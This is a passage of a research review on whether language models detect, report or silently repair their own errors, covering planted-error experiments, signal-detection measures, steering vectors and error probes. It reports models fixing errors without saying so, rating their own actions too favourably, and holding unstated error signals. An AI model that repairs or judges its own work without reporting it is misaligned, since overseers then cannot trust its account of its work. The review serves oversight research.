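Experiments on newer models show both re-solving and what looks like real checking. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) counted repairs and breakages for five models. The tests included SAT (logic problems like those Saunders and colleagues used) and BBEH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). The figures below are percentages of all questions.

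| Model and test | Right at first | Repaired | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, SAT | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

On the BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed a fifth of its wrong answers but made more than a third of its right ones wrong. Counting only the repairs might make it look as if the model was finding its errors. It was even less selective in Codenames, a word game, where it replaced its clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell.

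The SAT results are harder to explain by re-solving. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its errors without changing any right answer to a wrong one, whereas a model that solved every problem again would probably have got a few of those wrong. It seems more likely that it checked its values against the conditions and kept them if they passed, which is much easier than solving the problem. But Stav and colleagues scored the models' answers, not what they wrote about their errors, so a model could have done this checking without reporting the condition that failed.

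### A detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Re-solving could explain Claude 3 Haiku's repairs, but it leaves open why the model flagged only 10% of its errors when GPT-3.5 flagged 82%. The difference could be due entirely to how readily each model labels answers wrong, so it doesn't show that GPT-3.5 was better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

We can separate these possibilities with the measures of sensitivity and bias used earlier for Gemma's trivia answers. Here a hit is a wrong answer that the model flags, and a false alarm is a right answer that it flags. Sensitivity is d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms), and bias, c, is the model's threshold for flagging. Because we are now counting "wrong" verdicts instead of "right" ones, a positive c means the model is reluctant to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the same measures to decisions about when a model should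 act, calls a positive c conservative.

Take two imaginary models, each with 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones:

| | Reluctant model | Trigger-happy model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 10% (3 of 30) | 82% (about 25 of 30) |
| Right answers flagged | 1% (about 1 of 70) | 45% (about 32 of 70) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Threshold, c | 1.80 | −0.39 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 81% | 44% |

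The two models are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, though one flags eight times as many errors as the other. An overseer relying on the model that flags fewer errors would see mostly correct flags but miss 27 errors. More than half of the other model's flags are false.

The hit rates in the table are roughly those of Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The false-alarm rates are invented, because Li asked for verdicts only on wrong solutions. If GPT-3.5 would have flagged 82% of its right solutions too, its verdicts didn't help tell right solutions from wrong ones.

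The reluctant model can also fix more errors than it flags without any hidden knowledge of them. If it re-solves its problems with the success rate from the previous example, it repairs 9 answers and flags 3. Claude 3 Haiku's ratio of repairs to flags is almost the same, at 43 to 15. Li's data cannot rule out that Claude 3 Haiku was also re-solving with a high threshold for saying "wrong", though the similar ratio doesn't prove it.

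Comparing d′ in this way assumes that the model's evidence varies as much for right answers as for wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure for cases where the variability differs, and notes that AUROC does not require this assumption. Computing AUROC needs graded confidence ratings instead of a single yes or no.

The prompt can greatly change how readily a model reports mistakes. Tyen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on reasoning chains from a bracket-matching puzzle, some with mistakes and some without. When they asked one question about the whole chain, GPT-4 located 7% of the mistakes and reported a mistake in 2% of the chains that had none. When they asked for a yes or no at every step, it located 41% of the mistakes, but false alarms rose to 21%. When they also had it reason before each yes or no, it located 44%, and false alarms reached 86%. Tyen and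 colleagues suspect that every extra question gives the model another chance to find something wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues also give both rates for Gemma, as do Zhou and colleagues for the 15 models that checked one another's solutions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives them for language models that review recommendations, and illustrates the problem with a hit rate of 99% alongside a false-alarm rate of 58%. It also records "right-reason hits", in which a model rejects a flawed recommendation and names the requirement that the recommendation violates. Someone who has to act on the rejection needs to know whether the reason is correct, because a model that rejects too readily can reject a flawed recommendation for the wrong reason.

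### The same error in someone else's words

A model that fails to correct an error may be unable to correct it, or able but not disposed to. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these possibilities by planting the same error in two places. In the simplest version, the question is "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and the planted reply is "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn there when the reply appeared as its own, but replied that the answer was 2 when the error appeared in the user's message.

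Tsui defines a model's blind spot for these errors as

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A blind spot of 0 means the model recovers equally well from the user's errors and from errors in its own output, and 1 means it never recovers from errors in its own output. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. With errors planted in GSM8K solutions, the models reached the right answer 88% of the time when the user had made the error and 18% when it was in their own output. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, which Tsui attributes to training data with many examples of correction.

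Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89%. On the GSM8K errors, accuracy rose from 18% to 80%. "Wait" contains no information about arithmetic, so the models must already have been able to solve these problems.

Tsui also found that changing a model's hidden states had a similar effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, shifting the hidden states towards those produced by errors in a user's message raised accuracy on the model's own GSM8K errors from 2% to 31%. A random shift of the same size left accuracy below 3%.

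These results are good evidence that disposition matters, but "Wait" is still a hint that something is wrong, and every planted answer was wrong. Half of the questions in Tsui's easiest dataset had only two possible answers, such as "Which one is smaller, 1 or 2?" A model that switched its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would get all of these right. Switching would not be enough for the longer mathematics problems, where the model has to work out the right answer. Without results for right answers followed by "Wait", we don't know how many of them the model would change to wrong ones.

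The errors were also planted, and models may find their own errors harder to detect. When Tsui took errors that three small models had made naturally and presented them as the user's, the models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model could have caught in its own output, and warns that 64.5% is not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The small models may have lacked the knowledge to correct most of the natural errors.

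### Repairing an error without naming it

Tsui counted a correction whenever the final answer was right, whether or not the model mentioned the error. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test that comes closer to measuring whether a model reports errors. They planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning, asked the model to audit its work, and counted a correction only if the model named the false claim and rejected it.

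Models often failed this test despite getting the right answer, because they did not mention the claim that contradicted it. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected none of 30 planted errors in mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o corrected 40% and Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 53%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the false claim word for word in a separate message, presented as a user's writing, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. Llama-3.3-70B now rejected up to 87% of the claims, GPT-4o up to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 up to 93%. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the improvement was statistically significant in at least one of these conditions. The change mainly affected what the models reported rather than whether their final answers were right, since they had often been reaching the right answer already.

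These models can fix an error, fail to point it out during an audit, and then point it out when the same claim reappears under another label. Inability to recognise the claim as false is therefore not a good explanation for why they miss such errors in the audit. Chen and colleagues think the models fail to treat a claim in their own reasoning as something separate that they can reject.

Part of the effect has a simpler explanation. Repeating one claim on its own points the model to it, as a location hint would, while a model auditing its own reasoning has to find the claim among many others. Chen and colleagues tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-72B, by marking the repeated claim with brackets or tags without attributing it to another source. The marking produced some of the improvement, and attributing the claim to the system's memory added more. The models may also have made the silent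 repairs just by solving the problem again.

The effect of authorship also appears in more recent models. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate the same action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. The tests covered 10 frontier models and tasks such as judging whether code is correct and deciding whether to approve a change to a program. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for actions by other models or people. Tests that use planted errors could therefore understate how lenient a model is towards its own work.

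These experiments only partly answer the question for the strongest models of late 2026. Stav and colleagues show that Gemini 3 Pro Preview can repair many of its few remaining errors, but they don't show whether it would have pointed them out. *Self-Attribution Bias* shows that frontier models can rate their own actions too favorably, but it doesn't measure repairs. O3's high scores show that a reasoning model can find most mistakes in another model's work. A model could do well on all three tests and still not report its own repairs.

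## Do reasoning models correct errors without writing that they did?

Reasoning models often correct errors without writing that they did when somebody else has planted the error. Three of the four models that Phan and colleagues tested usually answered school arithmetic problems correctly even when their written reasoning never corrected a planted mistake. But they repaired few of their own mistakes this way. It is also hard to tell how often a model making a silent repair detects the error and how often it just redoes the calculation.

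### Planting an error in the reasoning

The duck problem is one of many that Phan and colleagues took from GSM8K and from MATH500, a set of 500 harder mathematics problems. For each problem, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the first few steps of a chain of thought, with an arithmetic error in the earliest plausible place. Its instructions were to make the steps sound natural, give no hint of a mistake and stop immediately after the error. The researchers put these steps at the start of the model's reasoning, and the model continued from there:

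(question, planted steps) → (rest of the reasoning, answer to the user).

A small model trained to check mathematics then compared the conclusion of the reasoning and the answer to the user with the correct answer. Phan and colleagues count a silent repair when the conclusion is wrong and the answer is right, and an open correction when both are right. This means they don't have to label every step, but they would also count a model as correcting the error openly if it replaced the false sum halfway through its reasoning without comment.

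R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. They made silent repairs on 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems with planted errors and 41% to 59% of the MATH500 ones. On GSM8K, they corrected the error in their reasoning less than 6% of the time. Qwen3-4B usually made its repairs openly. It corrected the error in its reasoning in 42.7% of GSM8K cases and 81.9% of MATH500 cases, and made silent repairs in 20.1% of GSM8K cases and either 10.8% or 5.8% of MATH500 cases (the paper gives both figures). Someone reading the models' reasoning would therefore see most of Qwen3-4B's corrections but very few of R1-32B's.

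### Did the models notice the error or solve the problem again?

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the planted error internally, and call this a "hidden critique ability". They considered two simpler explanations. The models may have memorised the answers during training, since GSM8K and MATH500 are public, or they may ignore the reasoning and solve the problem afresh when they write the answer. The table shows the percentage of all problems in which the models made silent repairs, for the original GSM8K test and four variants.

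| Model | Original test | New questions | Question hidden | Answer opens "Based on my thinking above" | Reasoning stopped at the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1 | 48.7 | 12.1 | 12.2 | 80.5 |
| R1-8B | 55.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 31.6 | 67.3 |
| R1-14B | 77.4 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 55.3 | 77.6 |
| R1-32B | 74.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 | 62.6 | 80.1 |

For the new questions, GPT-5 rewrote the GSM8K problems with different numbers, names and settings. Janet and her eggs became Carlos, who picks 30 oranges, keeps 6 for his family, juices 8 and sells the rest. No model could have memorised Carlos's earnings, but silent repairs were nearly as common as before in the two larger R1 models and more common in the other two. This is good evidence that memorised answers don't explain the repairs. The experiment does not test whether the models re-solve the problem, because a model that can solve the original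 problem afresh can solve the new one too.

Models could probably still re-solve the problem with the question hidden, although hiding it was meant to prevent this. In Phan and colleagues' example, the reasoning still contains every number in the problem: the 16 eggs, the 3 and 4 that Janet uses, and the $2 price. R1-32B only had to add 3 and 4 again. This variant also used the public problems, so a model might have recognised the missing question from its numbers.

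Opening the answer with "Based on my thinking above" encourages a model to use its reasoning but cannot force it to. In the printed example, R1-32B follows those words by working through the whole duck problem, starting with the 16 eggs. The phrase still removed between 15% and 43% of the R1 models' silent repairs on GSM8K, and at least 40% of those by the two larger models on MATH500. We would expect a drop like this if many of the repairs came from answers that did not use the reasoning at all.

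In the last variant, the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the planted error, and Qwen3-4B answered 80.5% of the problems correctly. In the original test, when the reasoning ended in a wrong conclusion, the model answered correctly only about 35% of the time (20.1 of 57.3). Phan and colleagues interpret the higher rate as even stronger self-correction. But re-solving the problem would also produce a high rate, because a model with no finished solution to copy has to work out the answer itself.

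The way the R1 models write their answers makes re-solving even more plausible. R1-32B's answer to the duck problem opens with the same sentence and goes through the same steps whether or not the reasoning contains the planted error. If it writes out a full solution every time, each answer is a second attempt at the problem. Having the models answer without any reasoning would test this directly. If R1-32B still got about 80% of the GSM8K problems right, re-solving would be enough to explain its silent repairs. Phan and colleagues do not report this baseline.

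*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a similar experiment with errors planted partway through a model's working. It uses the more neutral term "silent bypass" for a right answer reached without a written correction. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more of the planted material than those that bypassed it. This is consistent with the model either rejecting the planted step or never using it.

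### Evidence that the error itself makes a difference

The size of a planted error matters, so models do not completely ignore their written working. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed a number in working that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 had produced, then let each model continue. They read the results themselves and separated the repairs that acknowledged the error from those that did not. Two years later, Phan and colleagues described silent repair as, to their knowledge, undocumented.

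All three models repaired an error more often when the changed number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 made most of these additional repairs without writing that they had. The models' computation must therefore respond to the error in some way, even if only by making a model less likely to copy an absurd number into its next step.

Yee and colleagues argue that acknowledged and silent repairs come from different mechanisms, because the same change affects them differently. When errors were larger, GPT-4 made more acknowledged repairs and fewer silent ones. A single mechanism could explain this if the model mentioned an error only when it was obvious enough. That wouldn't explain the results for Claude 3 Opus, which acknowledged slightly fewer of the large errors and silently repaired many more.

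The researchers also varied the source of GPT-4's errors. Some were copying errors, such as giving a vineyard's yield as 7 tons of grapes per acre when the figure in the question was 5. Others were miscalculations, which appeared either once or twice in the working. GPT-4 was most likely to acknowledge copying errors and least likely to acknowledge miscalculations that appeared twice, while its rate of silent repair varied less. The correct value of a miscopied number is still in the question, so the model can compare the two.

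When Yee and colleagues told the three models to be "careful to notice and fix any mistakes", acknowledged repairs increased in all of them and silent repairs generally decreased. Some repairs may therefore be silent only because nobody has asked the model to look for mistakes.

### How often models silently repair their own errors

Planted errors show what a model can do, but an overseer also needs to know how often silent repair happens in ordinary use. Phan and colleagues ran the same models on the original problems, with no planted errors. These are the results for GSM8K:

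| Model | Wrong reasoning, as a share of all problems | Wrong reasoning but right answer, as a share of all problems | Right answers, as a share of wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.1% | 0.2% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 17.5% | 1.9% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 7.3% | 0.5% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 5.5% | 0.5% | 9% |

On MATH500, at most 0.4% of problems combined wrong reasoning with a right answer, which is two problems out of 500.

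Phan and colleagues emphasise that silent repairs occur on at most 1.9% of all problems. This is how often an overseer who reads every transcript should expect one. But the figure is low partly because these models rarely reach a wrong conclusion in their reasoning on such easy problems. To find how often they silently repair wrong reasoning, we have to divide by only the cases where the reasoning was wrong. For R1-8B, silent repairs occur on 1.9% of problems and wrong reasoning on 17.5%, so the model silently repairs about 11% of its wrong reasoning.

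The choice of denominator hardly affects the R1 models' planted-error results, because nearly all of their reasoning in those cases ended in a wrong conclusion. R1-8B's planted-error rate of 55% should therefore be compared with 11% rather than 1.9%, which makes silent repair about five times as common with planted errors, not 29 times.

Problem difficulty is a simpler explanation for the low correction rate on natural errors than the one Phan and colleagues infer, that models do not use their critique ability unless someone plants an error. Planted errors were spread over all the problems, most of which R1-8B can solve, so a second attempt will usually succeed. Its natural errors are concentrated in the problems that are hard for it, where a second attempt is likely to fail too.

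The natural rates are also small enough for scoring mistakes to matter. R1-32B went from a wrong conclusion to a right answer on 0.5% of the GSM8K problems, or about seven, and from a right conclusion to a wrong answer on another 0.5%. If the checking model misread a few transcripts, those errors could account for much of both rates. The 11% figure for R1-8B is more reliable because it is based on about 25 problems, but it only covers errors still present at the end of the reasoning. The models may have corrected others earlier, with or without saying so.

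### The critique vector

To look for a mechanism behind the silent repairs, Phan and colleagues compared the models' hidden states. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces its own hidden state. For 1,000 GSM8K training problems, the researchers took one run with correct reasoning and one with a planted error and wrong reasoning, both ending in the right answer. They averaged the hidden states over the words of each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

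v_ℓ = (1/1,000) Σ_q [h_ℓ(planted error, q) − h_ℓ(no planted error, q)],

where h_ℓ is the average hidden state at layer ℓ and the sum runs over the questions q. They call v_ℓ the critique vector. To steer a model, they added a multiple of the vector to its hidden states as it wrote, replacing h_ℓ with h_ℓ + αv_ℓ. A positive α should make the model more critical and a negative α less so.

Adding the steering vector (α = 1) raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it (α = −1) lowered accuracy to just above 50%. In the pocket-money problem, R1-32B had accepted 5 × 8 = 30. Adding the vector led it to write that the product was 40 and to correct its answer to $60.

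The vector also affected how well the models located errors in solutions written by other language models, though much less. On ProcessBench, accuracy rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points with α at 1 and fell by about 1 to 4 points with α at −1. Replacing the vector with the input representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. On ordinary problems the gains were small. R1-32B solved one more of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, which raised its score from 63.3% to 66.7%.

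Some of the improvement in finding errors could come from a greater tendency to call solutions wrong. Qwen3-4B sometimes rejected more correct solutions when steered towards criticism. But overall accuracy rose, as did a combined score that penalises poor performance on either correct or faulty solutions, so this tendency probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The researchers also translated the vector into the vocabulary words it most closely matches. For Qwen3-4B these include "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", and for R1-32B "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the hidden states represent a conflict even when the text does not mention one. But the answers used to compute the vector contradict the reasoning before them, so a representation of contrast could arise as the model writes 7 after having written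 6, without being what led it to write 7.

Phan and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of run using the hidden states during the answer. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on GSM8K for every model. But the probe could be picking up traces of the earlier text, which is a correct solution in one kind of run and contains a false sum and a wrong conclusion in the other. Its accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the models detected an error.

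To check this, Phan and colleagues applied the probe to runs in which the model did *not* repair the planted error. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these runs as repaired, whereas a probe that responded only to repair should have classified almost none of them that way. Faulty reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the signal, though not all of it, since the probe correctly classified at least 98.6% of the genuine repairs. Phan and colleagues compare the 64% to 68% with the 50% expected from a coin toss and conclude that the probe detects something specific to repair.

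A better test used a new probe, trained to separate repaired from unrepaired runs when both contained planted errors. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.99 on GSM8K and between 0.86 and 0.96 on MATH500. Since both groups contained errors, the presence of faulty reasoning alone can't explain this result. However, the hidden states still came from the answer itself, where the repaired runs had correct sums and the unrepaired runs had incorrect ones, so the probe may have detected the result of the repair rather than its cause.

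The steering experiments are more informative than the probes because they show that changing this part of the hidden state changes how often the model recovers. A signal that a probe can read doesn't always have such an effect. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) found a signal that predicted errors well, but they could not use it to fix them.

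### A search for silent corrections in unedited working

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) searched, without planting any errors, for what they call restoration errors, in which a model makes a mistake in one step and corrects it in a later step or the final answer without acknowledging it. They tested five models that write step-by-step working but have no separate reasoning stage, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models worked through the roughly 23,000 problems in GSM8K, MATH (the larger collection behind MATH500) and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the working in several passes.

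The checks flagged at most 0.12% of correct responses on GSM8K and about 2% on MATH and MMLU. Arcuschin and colleagues reported no evidence of restoration errors except in cases where the model had probably seen the problem in training. A model that remembers an answer can give it even when its written reasoning contains mistakes.

This null result does not rule out silent repair, because the researchers could not distinguish it from memorisation. Every dataset contained problems published before the models' training ended, so memorisation could explain any case they found. Their evidence that models had memorised problems came from a different source, an old university mathematics competition whose questions some models could partly recite.

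Not all the flagged cases are clear examples of silent repair. In one that looks genuine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to work out when a film star should leave for a premiere. It wrote that she must leave 9 minutes before her co-star arrives, changed this to 21 minutes without comment, and gave the right final answer. In another, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that someone must stand at least a foot beyond a dragon's flames to be safe, which is hardly a mistake. In a third, DeepSeek V3 got a negative price for a banana, but it openly suggested that the problem contained an error before continuing with a positive price.

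This search by Arcuschin and colleagues did not include reasoning models, so it doesn't contradict Phan and colleagues' results with planted errors. Its flagged rates are also close to the natural rates in the R1 models and Qwen3-4B, and both are at most about 2% of responses. But neither group counted every mistake the models made along the way, so we can't say what share of natural mistakes models silently repair.

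In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that silent corrections "appear frequently in multi-step maths problems". They cite the paper by Arcuschin and colleagues, who searched for such corrections, found almost none, and attributed those to memorisation. Iván Arcuschin is an author of both papers. Barez and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, but there the researchers, not the models, introduced the errors into the reasoning. These sources support the claim that models can reach right answers despite faulty working, but not that they frequently correct their own mistakes silently.

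Barez and colleagues point out that a silent correction leaves an inconsistency in the text, so a careful reader can find it without access to the model's hidden states. For example, anyone who reads both parts of R1-32B's response to the duck problem can see that $20 became $18.

### Right answers after unsupported steps

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), a test of how well models reason from documents, reports a much higher figure. Ten models answered questions that required combining facts from several passages or drawing logical conclusions from one, and human annotators checked each step against the text. Of the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

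This does not mean that the silent repair rate is about half. *GRACE* counts a step as unfaithful if the source text does not support it, whether or not the step reflects what the model computed. If a model correctly recalls from training that a director was born in Paris, but the passages don't say so, the step is unfaithful but needs no repair. Unsupported claims were the largest category of errors in the questions about combining facts. In other cases, the faulty step may not have affected the answer. The logic questions were also multiple choice, so a model could sometimes guess correctly after bad reasoning.

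The test set is also unrepresentative, because Pham and colleagues wanted difficult cases and so chose responses on which three AI judges disagreed. The 49.5% figure shows that a right answer is weak evidence of sound working in such cases, but it doesn't measure how often models correct themselves.

The results also bear on what an overseer can learn by asking a model to check such working. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best checker overall, scored 81 out of 100 for telling faulty steps from sound ones but 72 for naming the type of fault. The two scores use different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap is consistent with detecting an error being easier than describing it.

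### Repairing a faulty rule without saying so

Models can also repair mistakes in their instructions without saying so. In *One Scale, Four Texts*, Rovai and Rovai (2026) studied published rules for grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and found that some eyes fit no grade and others fit two. In the English rules, for example, an eye whose only sign of disease is a hard exudate (a fatty deposit on the retina) has no retinopathy grade, because the lowest grade, R0, requires no signs of disease and the next, R1, accepts an exudate only alongside other signs.

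The researchers gave models the text of the rules and descriptions of eyes, and allowed them to answer "none" or "several". They counted a silent repair when a model gave a single grade even though the rules supported none or more than one. In one version of the instructions, they told the model to apply the text exactly as written, and in the other they described it as an experienced grader. Each cell below gives the number of silent repairs under the literal instructions, then under the grader instructions.

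| Model | Eyes with no grade (13) | Eyes with several grades (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reasoning off | 12, 11 | 22, 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, reasoning on | 5, 8 | 7, 12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | 12, 13 | 25, 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning on | 10, 11 | 21, 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, reasoning on | 2, 5 | 9, 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning on | 0, 0 | 6, 13 |

Reasoning reduced silent repairs in both models that could run with and without it, but much more in Qwen than in Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 never invented a grade for an eye that had none, but it often chose one grade when two applied. It got 40 or 41 of the 45 ordinary cases right, while Qwen without reasoning got all 45, so Opus's more literal reading may have made it less accurate on ordinary cases. There were only 40 faulty cases, and each Claude model answered each case once, so small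 differences in the table mean little.

The instructions had a clearer effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5 silently repaired 11 of the 40 faulty cases when told to apply the text literally, and 23 when told to act as an experienced grader. So in at least some of these cases, the model could have reported the problem but did not. An experienced human grader might also choose a sensible grade and move on, so the model was arguably following its instructions.

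Unlike corrections of a model's own errors, these repairs may have no right answer. For the eye with a single exudate, Qwen chose R1 without reasoning and R0 with it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose R0. Both grades lead to routine rescreening, so the choice does no harm here. Elsewhere in the same rules, an unstated order of priority decides whether a patient is referred to a specialist or screened again. A clinic that received only the model's grade would not know that the rules had left that decision open.

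## Does a model register errors internally that it does not state?

A model's hidden states often carry more information about whether its answer is right than its stated confidence does. Showing that this information is about the mistake itself is harder, because some of it is about how difficult the question is. A model could register that difficulty without detecting anything wrong with its answer.

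### How researchers build a probe for errors

Researchers usually look for this information with a linear probe, which predicts errors from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Yuan and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. A model writes solutions to 100 problems from MATH500.
2. The researchers check each final answer against the key and label the solution 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
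3. They run the question and solution through the model again and record the hidden state h at the last token, at several layers.
4. For each layer, they choose weights w and a constant b so that p(error | h) = σ(w·h + b) comes as close as possible to the labels. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
5. They train on four-fifths of the problems, test on the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has served as the test. They keep the layer with the highest average AUROC and try it on 200 new problems.

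The new problems matter because each hidden state in a small model such as Qwen2.5-3B contains 2,048 numbers. With so many numbers and only 100 examples, a weighted sum can usually fit even random labels perfectly.

A probe that does well on new problems shows that the hidden states contain information that separates right solutions from wrong ones. It doesn't show what that information is about. If a model gets most geometry problems wrong and most algebra problems right, a probe that detects only the subject will predict errors quite well. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the output changes to test that.

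### A probe that beat the model's stated confidence

Yuan and colleagues compared their probe with five other ways of predicting which of Qwen2.5-3B's solutions were wrong:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.82 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.72 |
| A probe trained without right-or-wrong labels | 0.72 |
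| Probability of the text the model wrote | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.67 |

The model's average stated confidence was 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. In one example, the model had to work out how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It multiplied the daily total of 260 litres by 30 instead of 7 and stated a confidence of 5, while the probe put the chance of an error at 93%.

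Even with only the hidden state after the first step of a solution, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its errors from the start and conceals what it knows.

### Four attempts to repair errors with the signal

If a model has a usable internal error signal, strengthening that signal or acting on it should help the model correct itself. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and none clearly worked.

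They first tried steering, which in this case meant subtracting the probe's error direction from the hidden states as the model wrote:

h′ = h − α(h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one. Setting α to 1 removes the error component, and larger values reverse it. The best result was a gain of 4 percentage points for the 7B model at α = 8, a setting that cost the 3B model 6 points.

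Next, they generated several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 12 solutions to choose from.

| How the answer was chosen | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56 | 72 |
| Lowest error score from the probe | 62 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 75 | 75 |
| Any right answer counts | 88 | 91 |

In the third attempt, the models revised their solutions. Revising every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points, and letting the probe choose between the original and the revision only undid that loss. Even when the researchers used the answer key to request revisions only of wrong solutions, accuracy rose by just 1 point. Even a perfect error detector would therefore have achieved almost nothing here, so the result reflects the models' poor revisions more than the quality of the probe.

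Finally, Yuan and colleagues took hidden states from a correct solution and blended them into a new attempt at the same problem. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They consider this their strongest evidence that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it reflects errors but has no influence on them. But a hidden state also encodes what the model has just written and what should come next. Inserting one from a different text disrupts that information too, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the error signal has any influence.

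A more targeted version of the same test, which subtracted only the error direction, raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of about 15 problems, so the model probably solved two more problems than before. That is too few to show whether the signal can support repair.

### Was the probe detecting errors or difficulty?

The probe's failure to choose between solutions is the most revealing of the four failures, because all the candidates answer the same problem. If the probe could separate right from wrong solutions to one problem as well as its AUROC of 0.95 suggests, it would pick the right solution from a pair of one right and one wrong 95% of the time. Using it to choose from 12 solutions should then have brought the 3B model's accuracy close to the 88% ceiling, but accuracy reached only 62%.

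Problem difficulty could explain much of the discrepancy. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, and half the problems are of each kind. A detector whose error score is based only on whether a problem is easy or hard will give a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 81% of the time, and the same score another 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 0.90. But because the detector uses no information about the solution itself, it does no better than chance at distinguishing a right attempt from a wrong one on the same problem.

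In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) expresses this as

AUROC_pooled = λ AUROC_within + (1 − λ) AUROC_between,

where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both solutions answer the same problem. Yuan and colleagues' main test used one solution per problem, so λ was zero and the 0.95 came entirely from comparisons between different problems.

Bulut also measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts success. For 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the model's success on its other attempts at the same problem reached an AUROC of 0.87. Bulut then rebuilt another paper's early-warning probe, which used a reasoning model's first four tokens. It scored 0.85 across problems but 0.50 among attempts at the same problem. A probe trained specifically to find differences within problems reached 0.56 after 32 tokens, and most of its signal came from three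 of the 22 problems.

The possibility that probes detect problem difficulty casts the most doubt on Yuan and colleagues' claim that the model knows from the first step whether it will fail, because they never tested the first-step probe on right and wrong solutions to the same problem. They did test the full-solution probe this way, generating five solutions to each of 50 problems. If the probe's scores are roughly normally distributed, the differences they found correspond to AUROCs of about 0.65 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.69 for Llama-3.1-8B. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the difference was slightly in the wrong direction. These estimates are rough because only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions, but they suggest that the probe detects something about individual solutions as well as problem difficulty.

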